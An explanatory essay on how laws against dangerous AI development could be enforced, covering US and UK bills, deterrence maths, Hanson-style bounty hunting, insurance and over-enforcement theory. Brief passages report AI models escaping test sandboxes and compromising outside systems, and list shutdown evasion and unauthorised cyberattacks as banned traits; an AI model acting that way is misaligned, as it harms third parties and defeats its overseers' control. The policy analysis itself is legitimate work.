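# Enforcing laws against dangerous AI development: bounty hunters, regulators, courts and the discretion of judges

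## What enforcing a law against dangerous AI development involves

Enforcing a law means finding those who break it and making them face consequences. Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) apply mostly to companies, and mostly to their training of large models. Training means running enormous quantities of text and other data through a program, on thousands of specialised chips, until it can write software, answer questions or operate a computer. Companies that train the most capable models are called frontier developers, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

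Legislators who want to restrict this work worry about models that could help someone build a weapon or break into computer networks. They also worry about superintelligence, a still hypothetical kind of AI that would outperform people at most intellectual tasks and that its makers might not be able to control. Events in 2026 gave the worry some substance. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a controlled test environment and compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*

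### Four tasks

Somebody has to notice a violation and gather evidence that would convince a sceptic. Somebody has to bring the case before a body with the power to rule on it. That body has to decide whether the accused did what the accuser alleges and whether the law forbids it. Then somebody has to set the sanction, which may be a fine, a prison term, an order to stop, or some mixture.

When a driver speeds, a camera detects the offence, the police bring the case, a magistrate decides it and a schedule of fines largely determines the penalty. Some regulators, by contrast, investigate, charge, rule and fine by themselves, and a court becomes involved only on appeal. A state can also go to court itself, as California has against OpenAI. The economist Robin Hanson would have private bounty hunters detect offences and bring cases, paid from the offender's fine.

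A British proposal from May 2026 shows how an AI law can divide the tasks of enforcement. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* describes an amendment by the Labour MP Alex Sobel that would give ministers an emergency power to shut down datacentres or AI systems that pose a catastrophic risk. Datacentre operators would install the shutdown equipment, and a minister would judge the danger and give the order. The minister would therefore accuse, decide and sanction in a single step, but the operator would get as much notice as possible so that it could challenge the order in the High Court. The government did not back the proposal.

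### Three kinds of law

How hard each task is depends on what the law requires. A ban forbids some training or research. A duty to take precautions allows the work if the developer takes care, and a duty to disclose requires only that the developer publish or report certain facts about the work.

The most far-reaching proposal for a ban is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would ban anyone from developing, deploying, possessing or funding such a system. According to the Hong Kong news site HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*,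 the ban would also cover any system with a "precursor" trait, such as evading shutdown commands, carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks or improving itself.

The bill would also temporarily bar companies from training or modifying any model that takes at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and safety rules in place. A developer can calculate the number of operations from its chips and their running time. Both versions of the bill were still in committee in November 2026, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Democrats then won both chambers on 3 November, which makes a hearing more likely, but President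 Trump has resisted calls for more government oversight of AI and could veto the bill.

In Britain, Sobel introduced a bill in September 2026 to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence. The bill defines superintelligence by its potential consequences, as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or get around the human authorities. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reported that more than 70 MPs and peers supported the bill and that the government called it the wrong approach. Such a bill rarely becomes law without government support, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, written before a second reading set for 13 November, gave it little chance of passing.

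Both bills have roots in earlier open letters. In 2023 signatories asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. In 2025 the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, with others, called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" on its safety and "strong public buy-in". Sanders drew on both texts in *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), which explains a separate bill, before the U.S. Senate (2026) since March, that would halt the construction of new data centers until Congress passes AI safeguards. Targeting construction has the advantage that building sites are hard to hide.

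No statute or treaty in force appears to forbid training an AI model because of what the model could do. An article on the Turkish news site Mynet, *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*, described the American and British bills as apparently the first to deal with superintelligence directly. Both would commit their governments to seeking a global treaty, which has yet to be negotiated. So nobody has experience enforcing a ban of this kind, and anyone arguing about how to do it has to draw on other fields.

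Duties of precaution are further along. *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that under Colorado's 2024 AI Act, a company that develops a high-risk system must take "reasonable care" to keep it from discriminating against consumers. The state delayed the act's start date until at least June 2026. In July 2026, Republicans and Democrats in Congress jointly sponsored a proposal closer to the subject of this report, the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Mynet, it would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down their increasingly autonomous systems.

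The main examples of disclosure laws are California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December. Both require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, with civil penalties (sums payable to the state without a criminal conviction) for those that do not. The EU AI Act imposes duties of both disclosure and precaution.

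Anyone can detect a missing safety framework by looking at the company's website, but it may take an insider to expose a false one. Under a "reasonable care" law, most of the difficulty is in deciding whether the company broke it, because a court has to work out what a careful developer would have done. With a ban, the hardest part is detecting violations, because a company that trains a forbidden model has a strong reason to hide it.

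### When a penalty deters

Economists usually start from an offender who weighs costs. Write G for what the offender gains by breaking the law, F for the fine, and p for the chance of actually having to pay it. The law deters this offender when

p × F > G.

An offender is punished only if someone detects the violation, someone brings a case, and the case succeeds. So p, usually shortened to "being caught", is the product of the chances of these three steps.

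Suppose, using invented figures, that a forbidden training run would be worth $300 million to a company. Enforcers have a 50% chance of detecting the run, an 80% chance of bringing a case if they do, and a 75% chance of winning that case. The overall chance of a fine is then p = 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.3, so the fine has to exceed $300 million ÷ 0.3, or $1 billion, to deter the company. If the chance of detection drops to 10%, p falls to 0.06 and the necessary fine rises to $5 billion.

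A Senate bill of September 2025 would make a violator owe at least $1 million for each day the violation continues, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. A 90-day violation would cost at least $90 million, and the company in the example would go ahead even if it were certain to pay that amount.

Raising the fine works only until it exceeds what the offender can pay. If the company is worth $600 million, a fine of $5 billion deters it no more than a fine of $600 million, and the expected fine is still only 0.3 × $600 million = $180 million, well short of the gain. Lawyers use the term "judgment-proof" for an offender who cannot pay what the harm would justify. The remaining remedies in the example are to raise p above one half or to threaten something other than money. The Sanders and Casar bill does the latter by threatening prison, which executives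 cannot leave to the shareholders as they can a fine. Individuals who recklessly break certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, a maximum that the bill's sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

The formula also works only if the offender knows it is breaking the law and values the prize realistically. A developer may cross a legal line by accident because nobody could predict what the model would be able to do. And a company convinced that the first superintelligence will bring it unlimited wealth may put G so high that no fine could outweigh it. The law then has to stop the company's work physically or by order.

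### Why AI development is hard to police

AI development happens inside the company. People downstream of a factory can see and smell the pollution it puts in a river, but a training run leaves few traces outside the building apart from high electricity use. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, found "systemic opacity" in the industry, with gaps in public knowledge about data acquisition, security practices and testing before release. They recommended protection for whistleblowers and a legal safe harbour for outside evaluators, both of which help evidence reach people outside the company.

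Sometimes a company does not know what its own models have done. After OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026, Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity tests and discovered that its models had reached the internet and compromised the infrastructure of three organisations. Mondaq attributed this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner about the test environment. An inspector who had only asked Anthropic about such incidents a month earlier would have received an honest but incorrect answer.

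The evidence needed to enforce such a law is technical. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) warned that dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and go undetected. They proposed giving regulators information about development from the start, through registration, reporting and possibly licences. Licences make detection simpler because an enforcer can first check whether a company has one, but they don't establish what a model can do. The UK's AI Security Institute has found signs that as models grow more capable, it may become harder to detect when they break the rules of a task.

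Few people can interpret this kind of evidence, and those who can do not always agree. Bommasani and colleagues noted that the field lacks a rigorous science of AI evaluation. Many of the people with the relevant skills work for the developers, so a court or agency that wants an independent expert has few to choose from.

Harm may also be irreversible, and then a penalty afterwards comes too late to help anyone. *Mapping AI Policy* argues that, in general, prevention is worth more when the damage can't be undone. The primer adds that a preventive law has to predict the harm, and that with a technology that has so many uses, such a law is likely to catch harmless work too. How much weight irreversibility deserves depends on how probable the worst outcomes are, and Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that experts disagree about that.

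Lastly, the firms are rich, which helps enforcement because they can pay fines that would bankrupt a smaller offender. But they can also treat a modest fine as a cost of business, hire the best lawyers and outlast a public agency in court. Even their wealth would not cover the damage from a catastrophe.

### Discretion

An enforcer has discretion when the law leaves it free to choose among several permitted actions. Every one of the four tasks has some.

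Detecting violations requires discretion about where to look. The proposed Department of Artificial Intelligence would monitor frontier systems throughout their life. No staff could test everything, so its officials would choose which companies to visit and which capabilities to test.

Prosecutorial discretion is the freedom not to pursue a known violation. It spares people from prosecution for trivial offenses, but it also means that a law can go unenforced. The Trump administration has prioritized AI innovation and ruled out mandatory licensing of new models. If Congress passed a ban on dangerous AI development over the administration's objections, federal prosecutors who answer to it would choose which violations to charge.

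The vaguer a law is, the more discretion judges have in applying it. Lawyers distinguish a rule, which fixes the test in advance, from a standard, which leaves the judge to fill in its content. The threshold of 10²⁵ operations is a rule, and "reasonable care" is a standard. The Sanders and Casar bill contains both, and Del Schlangen, in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), attacked its vaguer parts. One of the bill's six precursor traits is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had just estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because of AI's own contribution to the research. Schlangen thought it debatable whether a doubling counts as "greatly". But he pointed out that "automate" has no such qualifier,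 and that the sponsors had themselves said today's models can automate research. Read literally, the ban would then cover systems that frontier developers already run.

The objection to the drafting is fair, but a precise rule has problems too. A limit on computing power misses dangerous models that take less computing to train. It also goes out of date quickly, so the House bill has the head of the new department revise the number every year, which shifts discretion from the judge to an official. Anderljung and colleagues, who tried to define frontier AI in 2023, conceded that their definition was not precise enough for regulatory use.

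Discretion can be widest over the sanction. A sentence of "up to 20 years" can be anything from a token term to two decades, and a penalty of "not less than $1,000,000" a day has a minimum but no maximum. For companies, the penalties in the Sanders and Casar bill include dissolution and the seizure of assets. The department could also have a system disconnected from the internet or made inoperative, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Whoever gives that order may affect a company more than any judge who later fines it.

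Wide discretion lets an enforcer respond to technology that the legislature did not foresee, but it also lets the enforcer favour some companies over others. It makes p and F harder to predict, which weakens deterrence for optimistic companies. Private hunters, public officials and judges differ in what they know, what they stand to gain and who can correct them, so a legislature has to decide who should do each of the four tasks and how much freedom they should have.

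## Bounty hunters paid out of the offender's fine

In 2018 Robin Hanson proposed handing the detection, prosecution and punishment of crime to private parties. Legislatures would still define crimes, and courts would still decide who is guilty. In his scheme, called the fine-insured bounty, offenders pay fines, insurers guarantee the money, and private hunters who prove a case in court earn a bounty. Hanson designed it for ordinary crime, from jaywalking upwards, but a few writers have since proposed applying it to AI developers.

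### How the scheme works

Most lawsuits do not need police. Someone whose neighbour knocks down their fence knows whom to sue, and a court can order the neighbour to pay. Hanson (2018) argued in *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime* that this approach can fail when offenders plan ahead and hide themselves, their assets and the evidence. Modern states therefore employ police and prosecutors with special powers. Citizens do not fully trust these officials, so they constrain them with juries, rules of evidence and high standards of proof. Hanson proposed replacing the officials with a market.

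Everyone would have to buy liability insurance covering at least a few million dollars. A firm could sell this insurance if it showed that it had the money to pay claims. Hanson's slides, *Privatizing Crime Detecting & Enforcing*, add that an insurer could drop a client only at a renewal date known in advance, so it could not do so as soon as it became suspicious.

Nearly every crime would then carry a fine, which the insurer would have to cover. The insurance contract would determine what happens to the client afterwards. A client might get a lower premium by agreeing to a curfew, an ankle bracelet or a prison term on conviction. Only going uninsured would need some other official punishment. In Hanson's *Who Vouches For You?*, a shorter statement of the proposal, that punishment is severe enough to make the crime rare.

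Anyone could become a bounty hunter. Hunters would gather evidence at their own expense and take the accused to court. The first to prove the case would collect a bounty, which the fine would help to fund. A hunter who lost would get nothing, and hunters would have to pay for any harm they caused along the way. Hanson left open how far hunters could search other people's property and records.

Hanson's main reason for this system is that police officers protect one another. Officers in one force answer to the same chief and can agree to keep quiet, while competing hunters would each earn money by exposing a rival's crimes. Competition would also spread enforcement evenly. A hunter earns as much for convicting a friend of the mayor as for convicting anyone else, so nobody could quietly exempt some laws, neighbourhoods or people. With enough competition, he wrote, "only court judges could retain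 substantial discretionary powers". Judges would decide guilt and might adjust the fine and the bounty to the case. One reader replied that judges have let off their own kind too, which is the weakness in leaving discretion only to them.

Hanson's practical evidence comes from American bail agents, who guarantee that defendants will return for trial and hunt down those who do not. *Expand Bounty Hunting*, an earlier version of the proposal, quotes a 2008 New York Times article which reported that defendants with commercial bail were more likely to appear in court, and that those who fled were more likely to end up back in custody. The article also suggested that the agents do well partly because they choose their clients carefully. A bail agent also looks for a known person who has missed a court date, which is much easier than discovering and proving a crime nobody has reported.

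### What the fine and the bounty are for

A larger fine gives offenders and their insurers more reason to prevent a crime, and a larger bounty gives hunters more reason to catch it. Because the two amounts serve different purposes, a legislature can change one without the other. Hanson suggested a bounty that rises with the time since the crime, so that easy cases cost little to solve and hard ones eventually pay enough for a hunter to pursue them.

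In Hanson's *Bounty Hunter Blackmail* (2019) the fine equals the social harm of one more offence, divided by the chance of catching it, plus the costs of enforcement. With H for the harm, c for the enforcement costs and p, as before, for the chance of having to pay,

F = H ÷ p + c.

The first part of the rule is older than Hanson's scheme. Friedman (1981) quoted it from the legal scholar Richard Posner, who said the best penalty equals the act's social cost divided by the probability of imposing the penalty.

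Suppose an offence does $30,000 of harm, hunters catch 30% of offenders, and enforcement costs $10,000 a case. The fine is then $30,000 / 0.3 + $10,000 = $110,000, and an offender who keeps quiet can expect to pay 30% of that, or $33,000. Hanson would lower the fine for offenders who turn themselves in quickly, since they are certain to pay (p = 1) and nobody has to hunt them (c = 0). Their fine would be $30,000, so confessing is slightly cheaper than hiding. An offender who thinks the chance of capture is only 10% will still hide, because the expected fine is then $11,000.

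Hanson expects the bounty to be well below the fine. Hunters will enter the business as long as it is profitable, so their average spending on a case should end up close to the bounty. The fine has to cover that spending as well as the direct harm. If the bounty made up almost the whole fine, most of the cost of the crime would come from hunting offenders, and society might do better to legalise the act. Hanson had earlier preferred to keep the bounty close to the fine, since a wide gap gives hunters and offenders a reason to settle privately.

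A fine set by Hanson's rule works as a price. In the earlier example, a forbidden training run is worth $300 million to the company and the chance of a fine is 0.3. If the run's expected harm is $200 million, the fine is about $667 million plus enforcement costs. The company can expect to pay little more than $200 million if enforcement is cheap, so it goes ahead. By Hanson's rule, this is the right result because the gain exceeds the harm. A legislature that wants no such training at all has to base the fine on the offender's gain, the other criterion Friedman considered.

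The rule also needs a figure for p, and nobody can count the crimes that go undetected. In his slides, Hanson proposes that the state divide the country into perhaps 100 regions and occasionally pick one at random, where everyone would temporarily lose most of their privacy. Betting markets would forecast the crime rate in each region with and without that loss, and the ratio of the two forecasts would indicate how many crimes privacy normally conceals. There are far too few frontier developers for such an experiment, so a legislature would have to guess p for AI offences. If it guessed 50% when the truth was 5%, the harm-based part of the fine would be ten times too small.

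### The version for AI

Extinction Bounties' *Intellectual History of Fine-Insured Bounties* lists two early attempts to apply the scheme to AI: Andrew Quinn's essay *AI Bounties Revisited* (2022) and a pseudonymous essay from April 2023. The second essay argued that even a moderate fine would discourage research on more capable AI if any colleague could report it. Quinn returned to the subject in a 2025 report, which he says he drafted with an AI tool.

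The Extinction Bounties website, which is unsigned and partly unfinished, has the fullest version of this proposal. It proposes huge fines for activities that could end humanity, and its first example is training a new frontier AI model. Anyone in the world could collect a bounty by supplying evidence that leads to a conviction.

Hanson wants to use bounties to enforce every law on everyone. Extinction Bounties restricts them to extinction risks, arguing that in everyday life under-enforcement and the occasional warning are valuable because they protect privacy and keep punishment in proportion.

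Extinction Bounties' *The Hook* illustrates fine-funded bounties with littering. In its example, anyone who drops a sweet wrapper owes $1,000 to the first person to report it. People buy cheap cameras to catch litterers, and some make a living from it. An insurer offers to cover 90% of a customer's first fine for $5 a year, a price at which it loses money if more than one customer in 180 is fined each year. *The Hook* predicts that hunters would push detection close to 100%, but offers no evidence for this.

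The AI version relies on insiders, because a training run takes place inside a company, not in public view like litter on the pavement. Extinction Bounties' *The Goal* argues that nobody can build an advanced model alone. A developer needs chips and specialists, and each specialist could gather evidence and sell it. Insurers would charge more to anyone whose work looked suspicious, or refuse to cover them. *The Goal* predicts that most researchers would change jobs rather than live with the risk, since they have other well-paid careers open to them.

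That last step is the most plausible part of the argument. A company might gain $300 million from a forbidden run, but an engineer gains only the difference in pay and job interest between this job and the next best one. A fine on the individual can exceed that difference without being enormous. Such fines work less well on the people who matter most to a project, such as founders with large shareholdings and researchers who believe they are building something of historic importance.

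### The chance that somebody informs

Quinn's 2025 report puts numbers on the danger from colleagues. Suppose a secret project has 100 staff and each has a 1% chance of informing. The chance that all of them stay silent is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one informs is 63%. If each has a 3% chance, the result is 95%. The general formula is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

where n is the number of staff and p is now one employee's chance of informing. The report prints it as 1 − pⁿ, which cannot be right. For a single employee with a 1% chance of informing, that version gives 99%. The report's figures follow the correct formula, so the slip does not affect its argument.

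A bigger problem is that multiplying 0.99 by itself a hundred times treats each employee's decision as independent, yet colleagues share an employer, a set of beliefs and often a financial stake. Suppose that half of projects are so close-knit that nobody would inform, and that in the other half each employee has a 2% chance of informing. The average is still 1%, but the chance of a leak drops from 63% to 43%. If informers are concentrated in one project out of ten, where each employee has a 10% chance, the chance of a leak drops to 10%. For a given average, differences in loyalty between projects always make a leak less likely than the simple formula implies.

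A careful developer can also reduce n. If only ten of the hundred staff know enough to incriminate the company, a 1% chance that each will leak gives a 10% chance of a leak overall, and a 3% chance each gives 26%. But the developer has to keep the secret over time. If each informed person has a 1% chance of leaking per year and nothing else changes, a project with 100 informed staff has a 99% chance of a leak within five years.

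Only the first informant gets paid, which also raises the chance of a leak, because an employee who suspects that a colleague is about to talk has a reason to talk first. Extinction Bounties' *The Gist* compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by betraying the others even though all would do better if everyone kept quiet. Once a rumour starts, everybody's chance of informing may rise together, and loyalty could collapse within days. The leak figures are therefore a reasonable illustration but not a forecast. Even after a leak, the informant still has to convince a court.

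*The Gist* contains a loophole too. In its main example, a drug dealer reports himself, gets his own fine back as a bounty and becomes immune to anyone else's accusation. The site's author considers paying a bounty to yourself "a feature, not a bug", because it makes it easier to leave a criminal group. But a developer could use the same trick to stay in business by having a friendly employee report each violation first and return the money. Hanson's version closes the loophole, because nobody collects a bounty when offenders turn themselves in.

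### An $82 billion fine

Hanson's formula runs into trouble when the harm is human extinction. Extinction Bounties' *How large should an extinction bounty be?*, which the site marks as an early draft, works out the harm from a small chance of it. American agencies value a life saved at roughly $7 million to $14 million when they judge safety rules, and the author takes $10 million. With 8.2 billion people alive and a one-in-a-million chance of extinction,

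$10,000,000 × 8,200,000,000 × 0.000001 = $82 billion.

This is the expected harm before dividing by the chance of punishment. Dividing by the earlier figure of 0.3 gives a fine of about $273 billion. The calculation also leaves out future generations. The one-in-a-million risk is only an illustration. At one in 10,000 the expected harm is $8.2 trillion, and at one in ten it is $8.2 quadrillion. Experts who disagree by a factor of 1,000 about the risk from a training run would disagree about the fine by the same factor, and no court could settle their disagreement with evidence.

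The author concedes that such sums are "far, far too large to impose" on people or even companies. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil pointed out that nobody can sue after extinction, and that no plausible insurance policy would cover even a million deaths. A fine for training the model comes before the disaster, but someone still has to be able to pay it. *foom liability*, a blog post, suggests penalties of about $10 billion, give or take a factor of ten, for an AI that escapes control and is shut down without clear harm to innocent people. Its author worried that with much larger penalties, only the wealthiest organisations could afford to work on advanced AI.

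Extinction Bounties proposes a much smaller fine to address this problem. It argues that a talented young person would not choose a career that costs $1 million every time a hunter proves a case. Someone might accept a single fine of that size in exchange for months of secret work, so hunters could file again for each new period in which the work continued. In the extreme case, the fine would be $1 million per person per day.

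A project with 100 staff would face fines of $100 million a day, so a 90-day training run could cost it $9 billion. The company that stood to gain $300 million would then give up the run if the chance of having to pay were above about 3%. For deterrence alone, the reply works in theory, although hunters would have to prove who was working on what each day.

But the fine no longer depends on the harm. *The Goal* promises fines "calibrated to match the potential societal harm", yet $1 million is 82,000 times smaller than the site's own lower estimate of that harm. Daily fines for 100 staff would reach $82 billion after 820 days, but only because the total grows with headcount and time. A ten-person team building something lethal would owe a tenth as much per day as a hundred-person team building something harmless.

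Hanson would let insurers and clients decide how much monitoring to accept because, when the fine reflects the full harm, they pay for a wrong decision. If the fine is far below the harm, they will tolerate risks that the public would not. The AI version is therefore closer to an ordinary ban with rewards for informants, and the legislature has to specify which work it forbids and which precautions it requires.

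Extinction Bounties' *What if someone cannot pay an extinction bounty they are guilty for?* proposes jail as the fallback for people who still cannot pay. Hanson would officially punish people this way only for going uninsured.

### Would anyone insure a developer?

The insurer guarantees that the fine is paid even if the offender can't afford it, and watches its clients to avoid having to pay. Extinction Bounties' *But Who Would Insure a Criminal?* argues that insurers would willingly cover honest people against accidents and false accusations, and would price dishonest people out of the market. An engineer with a one-in-1,000 chance each year of a $1 million fine costs the insurer an average of $1,000 a year. If suspicious chip purchases raise that chance to 10%, the premium must be at least $100,000, which few engineers would pay.

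Insurers have improved safety before. Extinction Bounties' *The Forward* credits aviation insurers with pressing airlines to adopt better engines, flight recorders and weather radar. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, gives nuclear power as another example. By the 1970s, insurers with very little data had estimated that a serious incident would occur about once in 400 reactor-years, which turned out to be roughly right. The latest government report at the time had estimated once in 20,000. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, and he accepts that insurers reduce harm only under the right conditions.

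Unlike airlines and reactor operators, which do not want accidents, a developer that deliberately breaks a ban wants to train the model, and an insurer that has already covered it saves money if nobody finds out. One reader of *Who Vouches For You?* made this objection, adding that insurers would avoid collecting evidence that a hunter might obtain. Trout describes a real case in cyber insurance, where insurers have sometimes provided lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the client, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. Even the fictional insurer in *The Forward* keeps proof of a company's violations in its vault and, according to rumour, later sells it to the founder. Hanson's discount for early confession is the best available remedy, since it lets the insurer save money by turning its client in.

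Such cover barely exists today. Trout reported in January 2026 that some insurers were excluding AI risks from their policies, and that OpenAI and Anthropic could not buy enough cover for the lawsuits they already faced. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds as a substitute. Investors in these bonds earn high interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. The article estimates that the bonds could initially provide $350 million to $500 million if five leading developers each paid about $10 million a year. That is less than 1% of $82 billion, although the market might later grow to several billion. The bonds would also be for damage from a disaster, and there is no reason to expect investors to accept the same terms for fines on a deliberate crime.

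*Extinction Bounties* proposes treating a refusal of insurance as a tip-off to bounty hunters. Its usefulness depends on how often insurers also refuse law-abiding developers. Suppose one developer in ten is breaking the law and insurers refuse 90% of those. If they refuse only 5% of law-abiding developers, two out of three refused developers are offenders. If they refuse 80% of law-abiding developers because nobody can price the risk, only one in nine is, which is hardly better than picking a developer at random. The market of early 2026 was much closer to the second case. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* makes the more modest claim that a failure to sell the bonds would suggest a higher risk of catastrophe than developers or regulators had assumed.

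Insurers' refusals would be more informative if they could model the risk better. Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* calls such models the missing component, since insurers that cannot model the dangers of frontier AI cannot reward safe behaviour. But the largest companies may not need an outside insurer. Trout notes that Google and Microsoft already insure themselves through subsidiaries, which are not independent enough to check their owners. Such a subsidiary could still pass Hanson's main test, the ability to pay. The richest developers would then monitor themselves, and only smaller ones would face a sceptical outside insurer.

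### An offence left "a little fuzzy"

Bounty hunters, insurers and developers all need to know what the law forbids, but *The Goal* suggests that the details should perhaps stay "a little fuzzy", with existing models generally allowed and the training of a more powerful one probably forbidden. Extinction Bounties' *The Catches* concedes that massive fines for poorly defined violations could scare researchers away from any advanced work, including work to make AI safer.

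Bounties make over-enforcement a worse problem than it would be under a public prosecutor. A prosecutor can decline to charge a safety researcher who technically broke the law while testing a dangerous model. A hunter with a 10% chance of winning a $1 million bounty will bring the case if it costs less than $100,000. *The Catches* relies on the rule that hunters earn nothing unless they win. That rule discourages baseless accusations but not borderline ones, and a vague law produces many borderline cases.

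A vague bounty law would do damage before any trial. If a safety researcher had a 5% chance each year of a $1 million fine because nobody knew how a judge would read the law, insurance would cost at least $50,000 a year. Established companies could afford this more easily than universities and small nonprofits, which do much of the independent testing. A limit on computing power, such as the 10²⁵ operations in the Sanders and Casar bill, would let insurers offer low premiums to everyone clearly below it. A bounty law therefore needs a precise rule more than a law enforced by officials does, even though precise rules about AI go out of date quickly.

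### Developers abroad

A national bounty could push forbidden work into another country. Extinction Bounties' *Making It Global* proposes a treaty under which all members adopt the same fines. Failing that, a coalition such as the United States, the European Union, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia could act together. As a last resort, one superpower could apply its law to foreigners, wherever they did the work, and pay whoever reported them.

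America already applies some of its laws abroad. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act covers bribery in other countries, and sanctions and export controls apply to foreign companies that depend on dollars or American goods. A foreign developer with American customers, investors or bank accounts would have a lot to lose by ignoring a judgment. The author thinks such a policy is very unlikely to lead to war, because it would affect only a few thousand researchers.

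A hunter earns nothing from a fine that no one can collect. A developer with state backing and no assets in America would not buy the insurance, and its government could refuse to hand over people or evidence. Extinction Bounties claims that an insurer's guarantee would stop even state actors from escaping through sovereign immunity, the rule that protects governments from foreign courts, but an insurer guarantees only its own clients. A foreign government that wanted the technology for its armed forces could also deter informants with threats such as a charge of treason. The scheme could reach foreign companies that trade with the country imposing it, but stopping a government project would still require diplomacy.

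## Whether paid enforcers do too much, too little or the wrong thing

Becker and Stigler proposed paying private parties to enforce the law before Hanson did, in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974). They wanted private individuals and firms to investigate offences, catch the offenders and prosecute them. An enforcer who won would keep the entire fine, and one who lost would pay the defendant's legal costs. According to Garoupa and Klerman, in *Corruption and Private Law Enforcement*, Becker and Stigler's main argument concerned bribery. A salaried official gains little from a conviction that may cost the offender millions, so a bribe can leave both better off. An enforcer who receives the whole fine has no reason to drop the case for a bribe smaller than the fine.

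Landes and Posner (1974), in *The Private Enforcement of Law*, replied that enforcers paid in this way would do too much. They noted that England had relied on a similar system for centuries, with no public prosecutors and with fines split between the Crown and the enforcer, and had gradually abandoned it in the nineteenth century. Polinsky (1979), in *Private Versus Public Enforcement of Fines*, showed that private enforcers can also do too little, especially when the offence is very harmful. Paying hunters something other than the fine could fix both problems, but a bounty below the fine brings back the bribery that Becker and Stigler wanted to eliminate.

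### Why a high fine attracts too many hunters

Deterrence depends on p × F, the probability of being caught times the fine, so a state can get the same deterrence for less money by raising the fine and catching fewer people, as Becker had already pointed out. But if hunters keep the fines they collect, a higher fine gives them a reason to put more effort into catching each offender.

An example with invented figures shows how large the difference can be. Each offence does $1 million of harm, and offenders can pay at most $10 million. Spending x million dollars per offence on enforcement catches the offender with probability

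p = x ÷ (x + 2).

A public planner sets the fine at $10 million and aims to catch 10% of offenders, so that the expected fine is $1 million, equal to the harm. Catching that share costs about $0.22 million per offence, since 0.22 ÷ 2.22 is roughly 10%.

Now suppose that hunters keep the fine. New hunters enter the business as long as the average offence brings in more than it costs to pursue, so they stop only when spending equals expected income:

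x = 10 × x ÷ (x + 2), which gives x = 8.

Hunters catch 80% of offenders but spend $8 million per offence, which is 36 times what the planner spends and eight times the $1 million of harm the offence does. They also deter too much. Offenders now expect to pay $8 million, so someone who would gain $5 million from the offence will not commit it, even though the gain exceeds the harm.

Most of the extra spending achieves little. When hunters raise their spending from $7 million to $8 million, the chance of capture rises from 78% to 80%, which brings in about $0.22 million more in fines. The hunter who spends the last million still breaks even, because most of the income comes from cases that a rival would otherwise have won. Landes and Posner compared this to trucks crowding onto a good but narrow road, where each driver ignores the delay to everyone else. A single firm with exclusive hunting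 rights would take the crowding into account. In the example, it would stop at about $2.5 million and a 55% chance of capture, or sooner if it also considered that deterrence would reduce its future income. That is still far more than the planner would spend.

The legislature could instead lower the fine to $3 million. Hunters would then spend $1 million per offence and catch a third of offenders, which brings the expected fine back to $1 million. But this costs four and a half times as much as the planner's policy, for the same deterrence. Landes and Posner proved a general version of this result, the over-enforcement theorem. They showed that even if the legislature sets the best possible fine for hunters who keep the fines they collect, the hunters catch a larger share of offenders than an ideal public enforcer would at the same fine.

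Real agencies are not ideal, and Landes and Posner said they had not shown public enforcement to be better in practice. They did offer some evidence that legislatures try to avoid over-enforcement. The US tax authority had repeatedly argued that a bigger budget would bring in far more tax than it cost, but Congress would not give it the money. A private firm in that position would have borrowed and expanded. The example is only suggestive, because Congress may simply have disliked tax audits.

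The problem largely disappears when offenders are easy to find. The victim of a broken contract knows who broke it, so the penalty does not have to make up for a low chance of capture. A frontier developer that fails to publish a required safety framework is just as easy to identify. Hunters might still waste money racing to file first, which contract law avoids by letting only the victim sue. The problem remains for secret training runs, because the less likely anyone is to find one, the larger the fine has to be and the more hunters the fine attracts.

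### Too little hunting when the harm is large

Polinsky argues that bounty hunters have to cover their costs out of fines, but a law that deters nearly everyone leaves few fines to collect. A public agency, by contrast, can run at a loss if the harm it prevents is large enough.

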